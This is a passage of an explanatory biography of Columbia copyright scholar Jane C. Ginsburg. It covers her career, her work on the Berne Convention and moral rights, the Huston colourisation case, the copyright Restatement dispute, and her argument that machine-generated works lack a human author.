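# Jane C. Ginsburg: copyright scholar at Columbia Law School

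## Who is Jane Ginsburg, and how did her career develop?

Jane C. Ginsburg (born 1955) is an American legal scholar who specialises in copyright, the law that gives creators exclusive rights in their works. She has taught at Columbia Law School in New York since 1987 and holds its Morton L. Janklow chair in literary and artistic property law. Much of her writing is about who should count as the author of a work under the law and what rights that person should have.

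Lawyers take her answers seriously partly because of her other writing. With the Australian scholar Sam Ricketson, she wrote a leading treatise on the Berne Convention, the treaty under which member countries protect one another's authors. She also co-writes a casebook that American students use to learn copyright. "Authors and Machines", which she published with Luke Ali Budiardjo in 2019, came out three years before ChatGPT. She works in two legal traditions, and the publications that Ginsburg (2026) lists in her curriculum vitae, which go back to 1979, include about forty pieces in French. Columbia Law School describes her in its profile, *Jane C. Ginsburg*, as "a staunch defender of authors' rights", and most of the work discussed below reflects that commitment.

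### Copyright, authors and moral rights

Copyright protects original expression. A novelist has rights in a book's sentences and detailed plot, but anyone may reuse its theme or the historical facts in it. Protection requires only a small amount of originality, but in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the US Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory did not have enough. Ginsburg analysed the decision in the *Columbia Law Review* the next year.

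American law also requires fixation: somebody must write the work down, record it or otherwise put it in lasting form. Since the Copyright Act of 1976 took effect, protection has begun at that moment, without registration. Lessig (2026), in *Zombie Copyright*, describes this as a move from a system that creators opted into to one that applies by default, and thinks the change turned out badly for them. (Published copies still needed a copyright notice until 1989.)

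The author is the person who creates a work and is normally the first owner of the rights in it. American law makes a large exception for works made for hire. When an employee writes a manual or draws a cartoon as part of the job, the employer counts as the author from the start. Freelancers are treated differently. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity had commissioned a sculpture and then fought the sculptor over the copyright. The Supreme Court held that the sculptor was an independent contractor, so the charity could not claim the work as his employer.

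French lawyers start from the creator's personal link to the work. They call their subject *droit d'auteur*, or author's right, and in principle only the human being who made the work can be its author. That link gives the author two sets of rights. The author can sell or license the economic rights, which cover copying the work and performing it in public, much as in the United States. The moral rights are the right to be named and the right to object to distortion of the work. A French author cannot sell these rights, which pass to the heirs after the author's death and never expire.

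A difference between American and French law decided a famous case about *The Asphalt Jungle*, which John Huston directed in black and white and a later owner had coloured. Under American law the studio was the author, so the owner of its rights could alter the film as it liked. Huston's heirs sued in France to stop a television broadcast, and in 1991 France's highest civil court ruled that the people who had created the film could invoke moral rights there, whatever American law provided. Ginsburg and the French scholar Pierre Sirinelli wrote about the ruling that year in English and French.

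The two systems are closer than this makes them sound. French law lets companies hold rights from the outset in some collective works, and in 1990 Congress gave American painters and sculptors a narrow version of moral rights. But American novelists and film directors still have nothing like the general French right, and Ginsburg has spent much of her career working on this difference.

### Chicago, Harvard and Paris

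Ginsburg earned a BA (1976) and an MA (1977) from the University of Chicago and a law degree from Harvard (1980). When she was a law student, only one copyright course was offered. She took it out of curiosity and had a great professor, she recalls in Columbia Law School's *Academic Focus*.

Her first publication was a student note, "An Author's Artistic Reputation Under the Copyright Act of 1976", which appeared in 1979 in the *Harvard Law Review*, where she was an editor. The note is unsigned, but Ginsburg lists it as hers in her curriculum vitae. Its subject is close to what French law protects through the right to object to distortion of a work, and the 1976 Act then had no separate provision for it. So her interest in the author's personal stake in a work predates her French training.

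After Harvard she clerked for a year for Judge John J. Gibbons of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. From November 1981 to August 1984 she was an associate at the New York firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman. While in practice she kept publishing, on copyright in works of history and on how a trademark becomes a generic word. In the autumn of 1983 she also taught the basic copyright course at Cardozo law school as an adjunct.

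Columbia's interest in her also dates from 1983. John Kernochan, a professor there who was some years from retirement, wanted a younger colleague to help him build an intellectual property programme and perhaps succeed him. According to Ginsburg (2009), in *Tribute to John M. Kernochan*, he read all the copyright articles by young and aspiring scholars, then contacted some of them for interviews. Her interview led to an invitation to teach one session of his class, which was called "Business Torts".

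Ginsburg spent the academic year 1984–85 in France on a Fulbright scholarship and earned a postgraduate diploma in intellectual property from the University of Paris II. She published two articles from this period in 1985. One explained a new French statute on the rights of authors and performers. The other, written with the French professor André Françon, discussed an artist's moral right to make a client finish a commissioned work. An American lawyer would ordinarily look to the contract instead, and might expect the artist to have at most a claim for damages.

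She joined Columbia as an associate professor in January 1987, became a full professor in January 1991 and has held the Janklow chair since December 1992. She received her French doctorate, with highest honours, in 1995. Few American professors earn a foreign doctorate once they hold a chair. She did not need the degree for any post, but it let her write about French law as someone qualified in it.

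### The Kernochan Center

Kernochan was a composer and music publisher as well as a law professor, and Columbia Law School's *John Kernochan, Intellectual Property Law Scholar, Dies* credits him with founding what is now the Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts. Menell (2025), in *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship*, found that Kernochan was the only law professor to file a friend-of-the-court brief in any Supreme Court copyright case before 1990. The brief supported the sculptor in *Reid*.

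The Center offers students externships, research jobs and introductions to practising lawyers. It provides policymakers with research and comments on proposals from the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers works and advises Congress. "We do try to be a voice for creators," Ginsburg told Columbia Law School. The Center offers artists and writers "Keep Your Copyrights", a guide to holding on to their rights, and since March 2025 a searchable database of infringement cases in the visual arts.

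The Kernochan Center also takes part in litigation. It filed a brief supporting neither side when the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a dispute over a tattoo based on a photograph of Miles Davis. The brief proposed a new test for deciding when two works are too similar, in which judges would ask whether the defendant had captured the elements that the first author contributed. The test is characteristic of Ginsburg because it makes infringement depend on authorship.

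Ginsburg now shares the post of faculty director of the Kernochan Center with Shyamkrishna Balganesh, who came to Columbia from the University of Pennsylvania in 2021. The Center's *Faculty and Staff* page lists both as faculty directors, though older pages, including her faculty profile, describe her as the only one. In 2026 the Center and its counterpart at Berkeley marked fifty years of the 1976 Copyright Act with two symposia, one on each coast, and Ginsburg and Balganesh both spoke at the first.

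### The casebooks

Ginsburg has co-written a casebook for each subject she teaches. American law schools teach largely from casebooks, which collect shortened court opinions with statutes, notes and questions.

| Subject | Title | Co-authors | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | *Copyright: Cases and Materials* | Robert A. Gorman, R. Anthony Reese | 10th, 2024, with a 2026 supplement |
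| Trademarks | *Trademark and Unfair Competition Law* | Jessica Litman, Mary L. Kevlin | 7th, 2021, with a 2026 update |
| Legal methods | *Cases and Materials on Legal Methods* | David Louk | 6th, 2026 |
| Legislation | *Legislation: Statutory Interpretation in Theory and in Practice* | David Louk | 1st, 2021; 2nd due in 2026 |
| US and EU copyright | *International Copyright Law: US and EU Perspectives* | Edouard Treppoz | 2015 |

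Alongside these she has a shorter guide for students, *Copyright: Concepts & Insights*, whose second edition appeared in 2024.

A casebook's editors shape what students learn mostly by choosing which opinions to include and cutting long ones down to a few pages. Most students never read the rest, so they understand a case through what the editors kept. The order of chapters also matters. A course that opens with authorship gets students into the habit of asking who made a work and what that person added, while one that opens with infringement starts them on what users may do. Editors also use the notes after each case to suggest which objections deserve an answer. Teachers can skip chapters or hand out their own material, so the casebook's influence is hard to measure.

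According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Jane C. Ginsburg*, her copyright and trademark casebooks "lead the field in both disciplines". The IP Hall of Fame's *Jane Ginsburg* praises her books just as warmly. Both are tributes from organisations that chose to honour her, and neither tribute gives sales or adoption figures. The number of editions is better evidence that schools use her casebooks widely, because publishers do not usually pay for a tenth edition of a book that few teachers assign.

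Besides her work on copyright, Ginsburg has written books on legal methods and legislation that teach beginners how to read a judgment and interpret a statute. Statutory interpretation was central to the most public quarrel of her career.

### Work outside the university

From May 2002 to April 2008, Ginsburg was a co-reporter (one of the lead drafters) for an American Law Institute project on cross-border intellectual property disputes. The Institute is a private body of about 4,500 judges, practising lawyers and academics that publishes statements of the law for courts to consult.

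Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying within its borders. Someone who puts a song online without permission may therefore infringe copyright in many countries at once. The songwriter then needs to know which court can hear the case, which country's law it should apply, and whether courts elsewhere will enforce the judgment. Ginsburg and Rochelle Dreyfuss drafted a treaty on jurisdiction and judgments and presented it at a World Intellectual Property Organization symposium in 2001. With François Dessemontet, they then wrote the American Law Institute's principles, published in 2008, which also cover choice of law. The principles do not bind courts, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits them with inspiring similar efforts in Europe and Japan. Ginsburg later helped write international guidelines on the same problem.

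Her other long-standing affiliation is with the Association Littéraire et Artistique Internationale (ALAI), a Paris-based organisation that promotes and defends authors' rights. She is one of its vice-presidents and president of its American chapter. She also prepares general reports for its congresses. She lists one for October 2026, in Opatija, Croatia, on who first owns copyright and performers' rights, a broader version of the question raised by the Huston case.

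Ginsburg testified on 28 July 2020 before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. The hearing examined how fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, fits into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act shields online platforms from damages if they take down infringing material on notice, and it forbids people to break digital locks on protected works. Journalists also consult her. In July 2026 she appeared on the radio programme *Marketplace*, according to Columbia Law School's *Anthropic Pays $1.5 Billion to Settle a Copyright Case* (2026).

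The British Academy elected Ginsburg a Corresponding Fellow in 2011. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2015, as did Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei in November 2024. The University of Liège is to give her an honorary doctorate in spring 2027. ChIPs, a network of women in technology and law, put her in its Hall of Fame in 2015 alongside her mother, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

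### The copyright Restatement

In 2014 the American Law Institute began a Restatement of copyright law, a rule-by-rule account of the existing law for judges to use. Ginsburg became one of its advisers, the experts who comment on each draft, and submitted written objections from November 2015 onwards. Her November 2024 curriculum vitae lists the position (Ginsburg, 2024). She resigned on 12 May 2025 together with Balganesh, Peter Menell of Berkeley and the copyright lawyer David Nimmer, so the July 2026 version omits it.

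The four advisers objected mainly to how the drafters read the copyright statute. Restatements developed in fields such as contract, where judges made most of the law. American copyright law comes from an act of Congress, so anyone who restates it is interpreting a text. The advisers thought the drafters should start from the statute's words and use one method of interpretation throughout. They accused the drafters of rewording the statute to suit their own preferences, and of relying on the legislative history in some places while ignoring it in others. They also thought judges would mistake the result for a consensus, although the Copyright Office and many of the advisers had objected repeatedly. The Institute had refused their request to record their dissent in the draft.

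The drafters replied in *Restating Copyright*, by Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues. They pointed out that the 1976 Act leaves a great deal to the courts. It says almost nothing about when one party is liable for another's infringement, and Congress wrote the courts' fair use doctrine into the Act without meaning to freeze it. They added that they had received more than 250 substantive written comments and revised practically every section in response. Members moved thirteen substantive amendments at the annual meetings. The drafters accepted two, found compromises on four, and opposed six, all of which the members voted down.

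Those numbers are good evidence that the drafters engaged with their critics. They are also consistent with the critics' complaint, since no amendment passed over the drafters' opposition. Testing the main charge, that the Restatement strays from the statute, would require comparing the two texts section by section, because a vote count isn't evidence either way.

The Institute's members approved the Restatement eight days after the resignations. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Copyright Is Approved* (2025) lists R. Anthony Reese, Ginsburg's co-author on the copyright casebook, among the drafters, so the dispute divided her from one of her own collaborators. The dispute continued after the vote. In February 2026 Senators Tillis and Schiff wrote to the Institute with questions about the project. The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Copyright Posts* includes the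 Institute's reply, which explains how it carried out the work.

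## What has she contributed to international copyright law?

For nearly forty years, Ginsburg has written about what the Berne Convention, the central treaty in international copyright, requires of its member countries and what it leaves them free to decide.

### How the Berne Convention works

Ten countries signed the Berne Convention in 1886, and more than 180 now belong to it. Before the convention, a French novelist whose book sold well in Brussels or London depended for protection there on whatever agreement France had made with Belgium or Britain. Berne was not the first treaty on the subject, as Ricketson notes in *The International Framework for the Protection of Authors* (2018), but it was the most significant.

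Its basic rule is national treatment, which requires each member to give authors from other members the rights it gives its own. If a Japanese publisher pirates a Brazilian novel, the novelist can sue in Japan under Japanese law, rather than Brazilian law, and receive the same protection as a Japanese novelist.

Equal treatment does little for foreign authors in a country that gives its own authors few rights, so the treaty also sets minimum rights. Members must give foreign authors control over copying, translation, adaptation and public performance, with some exceptions. Protection must usually last for the author's life plus at least fifty years. Since 1928 the minimum has included moral rights. Since 1908 the treaty has also barred members from making foreign authors register a work, deposit copies or print a copyright notice as a condition of protection. Lawyers call these requirements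 formalities.

These guarantees apply outside a work's country of origin, which for a published work is normally the country where it was first published. Domestic law governs protection within the country of origin, and a member may protect its own works less than foreign ones. Members may also generally refuse to protect a foreign work for longer than its country of origin does.

The internet has made the country of origin hard to identify. If posting a photograph online counts as publishing it, the photograph is published in every member country at once. In *Moberg v. 33T* (2009), a federal court in Delaware held that a Swedish photographer's pictures did not become American works when a German website displayed them, so he did not have to register them before suing. Ginsburg chaired a study group on the problem for ALAI, the authors' rights association, and was the main author of its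 2012 report. She returned to the subject in a 2021 chapter on the "conundra" of the country of origin.

### The United States joins

In 1988, Ginsburg and John Kernochan, the colleague who had recruited her to Columbia, published "One Hundred and Two Years Later", an article on the United States joining the Berne Convention. Formalities were a major reason for the delay. For most of the twentieth century, an American publisher who left the copyright notice off a book could lose the copyright, and an author who forgot to renew lost it after 28 years. American publishers often obtained Berne protection anyway by releasing a book in Canada and the United States on the same day.

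Congress had removed one obstacle in the 1976 Act, which replaced the renewable term with the author's life plus fifty years. Ginsburg and Moscati include that change in their 2023 history of copyright's duration, written in French, which begins with Locke and Napoleon. (Laura Moscati teaches at Sapienza University in Rome.)

When the United States joined the Berne Convention on 1 March 1989, copyright notice became optional. Congress kept the rule that owners must register a work before suing over it, but exempted works from other Berne countries. The treaty lets each country impose such requirements on its own works. A Brazilian novelist whose book was first published in Brazil can therefore sue in an American court without registering it, while an American novelist whose book was first published in New York must register first.

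Congress also provided that nobody could sue in an American court on the treaty itself, only on American statutes. It declared that existing law already satisfied the treaty's moral rights article, citing a patchwork of rules on, for example, unfair competition and defamation. Ginsburg has never accepted that existing law was enough. In "The Most Moral of Rights" (2016), she wrote that Berne requires members to protect the right of authors from other member countries to claim authorship, and that American copyright law has no general right of that kind. She called the narrow version that Congress gave painters and sculptors in 1990 "infinitesimal (and badly drafted)".

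Other countries can do little about it. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) TRIPS Agreement of 1994 adopted most of Berne's rules and made them enforceable through trade disputes, but it left out moral rights at American insistence.

The United States was also slow to protect older foreign works. Article 18 of Berne requires a new member to protect existing works whose term has not expired in their country of origin. Many foreign works had lost American copyright through a missing notice or renewal, or had never had it because their country had no copyright relations with the United States. Congress restored these copyrights only in 1994. Orchestra conductors, film archivists and others who had freely used works such as Shostakovich's music challenged the restoration in *Golan v. Holder*. Ginsburg (2010) pointed out that Article 18 lets a country make transitional arrangements for people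 who had relied on free use. The Supreme Court upheld the restoration in 2012.

### "A Tale of Two Copyrights"

In 1990 Ginsburg published a long historical article arguing that the French and American copyright systems were not originally based on opposite principles. Joining the Berne Convention had forced American lawyers to ask how far their law could move towards Europe's, and such a fundamental difference might have meant that it could not move very far.

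In *A Tale of Two Copyrights*, Ginsburg illustrates the usual story with a famous advocate from each side. The French scholar Henri Desbois held that the law protects the author because "a bond unites him to the object of his creation", while Lord Macaulay thought copyright "exceedingly bad" but accepted it because it encouraged people to write useful books. The two theories have different consequences for formalities. A government that grants copyright as an incentive can reasonably attach conditions to it, but if the right arises from the act of creation, nothing further is needed from the state.

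Ginsburg accepted that this contrast fits much of modern law. She then examined the speeches in the French revolutionary assemblies, the decrees of 1791 and 1793, and French court decisions applying them up to 1814. Isaac Le Chapelier, who presented the 1791 decree on plays, called a writer's work the most sacred and personal of all properties, and defenders of authors' rights have quoted him ever since. But he then treated publication as handing the work over to the public, with the author's continuing right as a limited exception. The 1793 decree required authors to deposit copies at the national library before they could sue, a kind of condition that later French theory rules out.

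The American sources were also less purely practical than their reputation suggests. Several states passed copyright laws in the 1780s, before the federal statute of 1790, and the Massachusetts law of 1783 described the protection of authors as one of the natural rights of all men. Ginsburg concluded that lawmakers in both countries had mainly wanted to encourage works that served national goals such as education. The two systems diverged later, when French scholars and courts developed moral rights during the nineteenth century.

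This removed a historical argument that had suited both sides. Americans could no longer dismiss moral rights as foreign to the nature of copyright, since France had started from a similar place and acquired them later. French lawyers could cite their own law's utilitarian past when they wanted to protect something as far from literature as software. But the fact that the systems can change does not show that they should, so Ginsburg's case for moral rights in America has to rest on other grounds.

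Some historians read the French material differently. A 1790 bill on press offences is often cited as evidence of a utilitarian current, but according to *Primary Sources on Copyright*, an online archive with scholarly commentary, it mentioned literary property only incidentally and was meant to last just two years. The archive's commentary also holds that Joseph Lakanal, who presented the 1793 decree, used language that French judges and legislators built on until 1957. These are fair warnings against reading too much into single documents, but they weaken Ginsburg's thesis less than they might, because she claimed only a strong instrumentalist undercurrent and relied on court decisions as well as speeches. Florence-Marie Piriou, then legal adviser to France's main writers' society, read the article as making this limited claim. In *The Author's Right to Intellectual Property* (2002), she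 accepted the educational purpose that Ginsburg had found, while noting that a definite current in favour of authors ran beside it.

### The Huston case

By then the French litigation over *The Asphalt Jungle* was showing how wide the modern gap had become. John Huston made the film in 1950 under a contract that, according to Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment*, gave the studio all his copyrights and denied him any claim to authorship or moral rights. Turner Entertainment, a later owner, coloured the film. Huston, who died in 1987, had compared colourisation to "pouring 40 tablespoons of sugar water over a roast", according to Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases*.

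Ginsburg (1988), in *Colors in Conflicts*, explained why a director whose film is a work made for hire has little legal recourse against the producer in the United States. The director has no copyright to enforce. State law might offer something resembling a moral right, but the director could probably waive it, and film contracts often contain a general waiver. The article won the Copyright Society's Seton Award.

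Huston's children and Ben Maddow, who co-wrote the screenplay with him, therefore sued in France. In June 1988 a Paris judge blocked the broadcast days before it was due. The channel, La Cinq, had offered to show the black-and-white version later the same evening and to host a debate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The uncolorized truth*. A second Paris ruling kept the coloured version off the air, the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST OFF* (1988) reported that November. The Paris court of appeal reversed this in 1989. It used American law to determine the film's author. Under that law the author was the studio, so the family had no moral rights to assert.

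Ginsburg and Sirinelli, in *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law*, describe the case as first and foremost a conflict of laws, because the family's right to sue depended on which country's definition of an author the French court adopted. That question had to be settled before any discussion of colour. National treatment doesn't settle it by itself, since a court must know who the author is before it can give a foreign author the same rights as a French one.

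On 28 May 1991 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled for Huston's family on the basis of two rules. Nobody may violate a work's integrity in France, wherever the work first appeared, and the person who creates a work holds the moral rights in it. French courts must apply these rules even when foreign law governs other parts of the dispute. Piriou reads the judgment as letting American law determine who owned the rights in general. On that reading, Turner kept the right to sell the film in France, but Huston's heirs could stop it from showing a coloured version. The Versailles court of appeal reheard the case and also found for the family in December 1994. Caslon puts the damages at 600,000 francs.

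The judgment protected Huston but set no general rule about which country's law decides who the author is. For films, the Berne Convention says that the law of the country where protection is claimed decides who owns the copyright. Ginsburg argued in 1998 that the treaty has no such rule for other works. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit adopted her point that year in *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier*, a case about a New York newspaper that had copied articles from the Russian press. The court quoted her, then used Russian law to decide who owned the articles and American law to decide whether the newspaper had infringed.

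The American Law Institute principles that she helped to write similarly apply, in general, the law of the place where the creator lived when making the work, or, for employees, the law that governs the employment. A work then has the same first owner everywhere, which makes licensing much easier. In the Huston case, that approach would probably have favored the studio, as it did in the court of appeal. But the principles also let a court apply its own mandatory rules, and a French judge could use that exception to reach the same result as in 1991. Ginsburg's framework makes ownership predictable for people who trade in rights, but it leaves a director's moral rights dependent on the country where the film is shown.

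### The treatise with Sam Ricketson

Ricketson published the first version of the treatise in 1987, as a history and analysis of Berne's first hundred years. Ginsburg joined him for the second edition, retitled *International Copyright and Neighbouring Rights: The Berne Convention and Beyond*, which Columbia Law School (2020) lists as a two-volume work that Oxford University Press published in 2006. The third edition followed in 2022. Neighbouring rights belong to performers, record producers and broadcasters, whose contributions many countries protect separately from authors' works. The book examines Berne's provisions and their history in detail, then covers the later treaties that build on them, including TRIPS and the two that the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted in 1996 for digital uses.

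Ricketson and Ginsburg interpret the Berne Convention roughly as international law requires judges to. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, and use the records of the diplomatic conferences to check a reading or resolve a doubt. The records matter because the convention's text, which delegates revised repeatedly over eighty-five years, doesn't address many practical points. For example, it gives authors control over public performance but doesn't mention religious ceremonies or military bands. The report of the 1948 revision conference shows that delegates understood that countries could keep small exceptions of this kind.

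That understanding became important in a trade dispute over an American law that let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying songwriters. The European Communities complained to the WTO, and the panel that heard the case in 2000 cited Ricketson's 1987 book. The panel accepted that Berne allows minor exceptions, but found the American exemption far too broad to qualify. Ginsburg analysed the decision the following January in a French journal, asking in her title whether it was a step "Toward Supranational Copyright Law".

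The panel used the book before she became its co-author, so that use is evidence of the book's existing authority rather than her contribution. Her own earlier work relates to the part of the subject that grew most between the editions. She had taught the private international law of copyright at the Hague Academy in 1998 and written two studies of digital networks for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

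Ginsburg has also written about the drawbacks of the international copyright system. In her 2012 lecture *From Hypatia to Victor Hugo to Larry and Sergey*, she asked how a universal digital library could deliver books to readers anywhere when authors' rights are enforceable almost everywhere. The ban on formalities makes this harder, because without compulsory registration a library may be unable to find out whom to ask for permission. In articles from 2013 and 2016, she examined how countries could improve ownership records without violating the ban.

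### "People Not Machines"

The treaty never defines the word "author". In "People or Machines", a lecture at Columbia in the early 1990s, Ricketson asked whether the word could cover a computer. According to *Who Owns the Output?*, a 2025 study of authorship and language models, he answered that national copyright laws had long assumed a human being who makes some intellectual contribution. Ginsburg took up the argument in *People Not Machines*, a 2018 editorial, and again in a 2020 chapter for a book in Ricketson's honour. In the chapter, she asked whether a quarter-century of new technology had given any reason to revise it.

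The textual argument rests on provisions that make little sense for a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus fifty years, a term that can't be measured for a computer program because it has no lifetime. The moral rights article protects an author's honour and reputation, and these rights continue after the author's death. Ginsburg wrote that admitting purely computer-generated works would drive out the human author and purge copyright of its "soul".

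The history supports the same conclusion. The delegates of 1886 could leave "author" undefined because their countries already agreed that authors were people, though they disagreed about what to protect. Their silence is weaker evidence than an express decision, since nobody at the conference was considering machines, but it still shows what they understood the word to mean. Later revisions added moral rights without changing that meaning.

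The obvious objection is that some national laws treat companies as authors, as the American rule on works made for hire does. Piriou notes that Britain's 1988 copyright statute gives the title of author to businesses such as cable service providers, and she cites the Belgian scholar Alain Strowel's remark that such rules turn "author" into a synonym for "entrepreneur". The treaty itself refers to the maker of a film as having "headquarters", which only a company has. If a corporation can be an author, the word cannot simply mean a human being, and a country might seem free to extend it again. *How Human is Human Enough*, an article on Chinese policy, finds that definitions of authorship vary greatly among Berne's members.

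Most of these examples are less damaging than they look. The law treats an employer as the author because an employee has written or drawn something, so the rule transfers the rights but still presupposes a human creator. The film provision distinguishes a film's "authors" from its "maker", and the company is the maker. Even the term for anonymous works, which otherwise runs from publication, is based on the author's lifetime if the author's identity becomes known.

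Britain's rule on computer-generated works is a harder case. The 1988 Act defined them as works with no human author, then named as author whoever made the arrangements necessary for their creation. Unlike other legal fictions of authorship, this one has no employee who actually created the work. Only a handful of countries have copied the rule, which is weak support for a new shared meaning of "author", though a defender could say that Berne leaves such matters to its members and that other countries have tolerated the British approach for decades.

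Ginsburg argues that authorship under the Berne Convention requires a human, and that any special protection for machine output would fall outside the treaty. A country may still create such a right, but the treaty would not require it to extend the right to foreigners or require other members to recognise it. The European Union's 1996 database right works similarly. It protects investment rather than authorship, and the Union offers it to outsiders only by agreement.

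## How did she come to write about machine authorship, and what does she argue?

Long before she wrote about computers, Ginsburg studied human creators in "The Concept of Authorship in Comparative Copyright Law" (2003). She defined an author as someone who thinks up a work and "supervises or otherwise exercises control over its execution", and argued that people can become authors without intending to.

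The Kernochan Center later held a symposium called "Copyright Outside the Box", and a Columbia law journal published the papers in 2016. Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, thanked Ginsburg for inviting her. Bridy thought the Copyright Office had no basis in the statute for refusing to register a song by the Datatron, an early computer that composed by six rules. James Grimmelmann disagreed in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016). He thought that someone who programs a computer to automate part of the work deserves no less credit. Boyden (2016), in *Emergent Works*, called the question of machine authorship "a sort of copyright koan" that had tempted scholars since the 1960s without ever seeming urgent.

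Ginsburg then took up the subject with Luke Ali Budiardjo, a 2018 graduate of Columbia Law School. The abstract of their article, *Authors and Machines*, was circulating in August 2018, and the article came out in 2019. Its argument starts from a Supreme Court case about a photograph, and Ginsburg published a book on that case in 2020. She and Budiardjo say they are developing her 2003 definition, but they give no personal reason for applying it to machines. It is reasonable to infer that the symposium prompted the article, since they cite Grimmelmann's and Boyden's papers, as well as the 2012 article on which Bridy based hers.

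### Oscar Wilde's portrait

In 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles company printed copies without permission. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "writings" of "authors". Burrow-Giles argued that a photograph was not the writing of an author, because a camera only records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court ruled for Sarony in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), reasoning that the picture came from his "own original mental conception" because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light.

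An assistant apparently operated the camera for Sarony, and neither the Supreme Court nor the court below considered whether the assistant had a claim. In *Authors and Machines*, Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that a person can leave the physical work to a machine or a helper and still be the author. But paying for a picture or supplying the equipment isn't enough. English judges had said so the year before the Supreme Court's decision, in a case about a photograph of an Australian cricketer.

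Ginsburg and Budiardjo derive two requirements for authorship from such cases. The author must have a conception, meaning a detailed creative plan, and must carry out or control the execution that turns the plan into a fixed work. The author need not predict the result. Jackson Pollock was an author even though he could not know where each drop of paint would land, and so was Abraham Zapruder, who filmed President Kennedy's assassination by chance.

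An amanuensis is a helper who carries out someone else's plan without making creative choices, like a stenographer taking dictation. Two American cases differ in whether the person with the plan controlled how the helper worked. In the first, a man described a map of a seaside community in detail and supervised the printer who drew it, and the court held that the man was the sole author. In the second, a producer ordered a fifteen-second animated flight over Japan, supplied a topographical map and tried to control the work by suggesting changes, some of which the animator ignored. The court held that the animator was the sole author.

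Animals can also interrupt an author's control. A macaque called Naruto took a well-known photograph of himself with David Slater's camera. If, as Slater says, he framed the shot, set the lighting and waited for a monkey to press the button, then he is the author. If the monkey grabbed the camera and did all this himself, the picture has no author, because the law recognises only human authors.

### Which human is the author?

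Ginsburg and Budiardjo think "Can a computer be an author?" is the wrong question. They argued in 2019 that a human assistant carrying out an author's instructions can become an author by dropping them and following her own ideas, but a computer cannot go off on a "frolic of its own". They thought machine learning made no difference, because people still choose a model's task, its training data and the measure of success. Programmers sometimes can't explain how the model reaches its results, but they don't need to, just as a photographer doesn't need to understand the inside of a camera.

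That leaves the designer of the machine and its user. With an ordinary tool such as Photoshop or a word processor, the user is the author. A fully generative machine needs almost nothing from its user, so its designer is the author. Their example is AARON, a program that Harold Cohen built to paint pictures, often while he slept. Cohen would be the author even of pictures that AARON made after he died in 2016. American copyright now lasts seventy years after the author's death, so a picture made in 2066 would have twenty years of protection and one made in 2087 would have none.

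A partially generative machine, such as Google Translate, combines creative contributions from its designer and its user. Google Translate's engineers control how it translates but don't know what text anyone will enter, so they have no complete plan for any particular translation. The user supplies the text but has no control over how the program translates it. Unless the engineers and the user collaborate on a translation, it is authorless.

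Ginsburg and Budiardjo classify a machine as fully or partially generative by asking whether its designer could have anticipated everything a user might do with it. The designers of Tetris could have, but the designers of Minecraft could not, because its players build whatever they like out of blocks. Ginsburg and Budiardjo admit that courts may find the test hard to apply. An image generator that accepts any text clearly falls in the same category as Google Translate.

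Their theory applies less comfortably to Paul, a drawing robot that Patrick Tresset built to sketch in his own style. Under it, a person who seats a friend in front of Paul's camera is the author of the sketch, because positioning the sitter counts as execution. If Paul worked from uploaded image files instead, the sketches might have no author. This distinction follows from the theory, but it makes authorship depend on a small difference in how people use the machine.

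### "Draw me a sheep!"

In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, the prince orders a stranded aviator to draw him a sheep. Ginsburg and Budiardjo vary his instructions to show how authorship changes. The last column applies their reasoning to an image generator.

| The prince's order | If the aviator draws | If an image generator draws |
|---|---|---|
| "Draw me a sheep!" | The aviator is the author | Nobody is the author |
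| A detailed description of the sheep | They may be co-authors | Nobody is the author, unless the prince also controls how the generator makes the picture |
| A description so complete that the aviator makes no choices | The prince is the author | The same as above |

A short prompt such as "a sheep in a field" supplies only an idea, which copyright never protects. A long one might specify the curl and colour of the fleece, the shape of the body, whether the mouth is open and where the light falls. That much detail may well amount to a conception, but the prompt's writer still doesn't control the execution. Two people who enter the same words will get the same picture, except for random variation that the designers built in. The prompt may be a literary work, in which case its writer could stop others copying the words but not the picture.

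Many users revise a prompt repeatedly, much as the prince rejects several sheep. With a human artist, this might make the prince a co-author, because he and the artist would be responding to each other. Ginsburg and Budiardjo don't think the same is true with a machine. They compare its user to the reader of a "Choose Your Own Adventure" book, who picks a path through the story but can't add to it.

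The map case creates a difficulty for Ginsburg and Budiardjo. If detailed instructions made a man the author of a map he didn't draw, and a computer follows instructions more closely than any printer, then a detailed prompt should make its writer an author too. They can reply that the man supervised the drawing and left only transcription to the printer, whereas a text prompt leaves the generator to determine most of what a viewer sees. This reply is convincing for text prompts, but less so for someone who fixes the composition with a sketch and then corrects the picture part by part. That person is using the generator much more like an ordinary tool, and could be the author under Ginsburg and Budiardjo's theory.

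### Two ways to avoid authorless outputs

One possible reform would make the programmer and the user joint authors, since the programmer supplies the execution and the user may supply the plan. American law requires joint authors to intend, when they do their work, to merge their contributions into a single whole. Ginsburg and Budiardjo read this as requiring actual collaboration when the contributions can't be separated. The programmer and the user of an image generator are usually strangers who contribute at different times. Joint ownership would also be awkward, because either owner could license the picture but would owe the other a share of the income.

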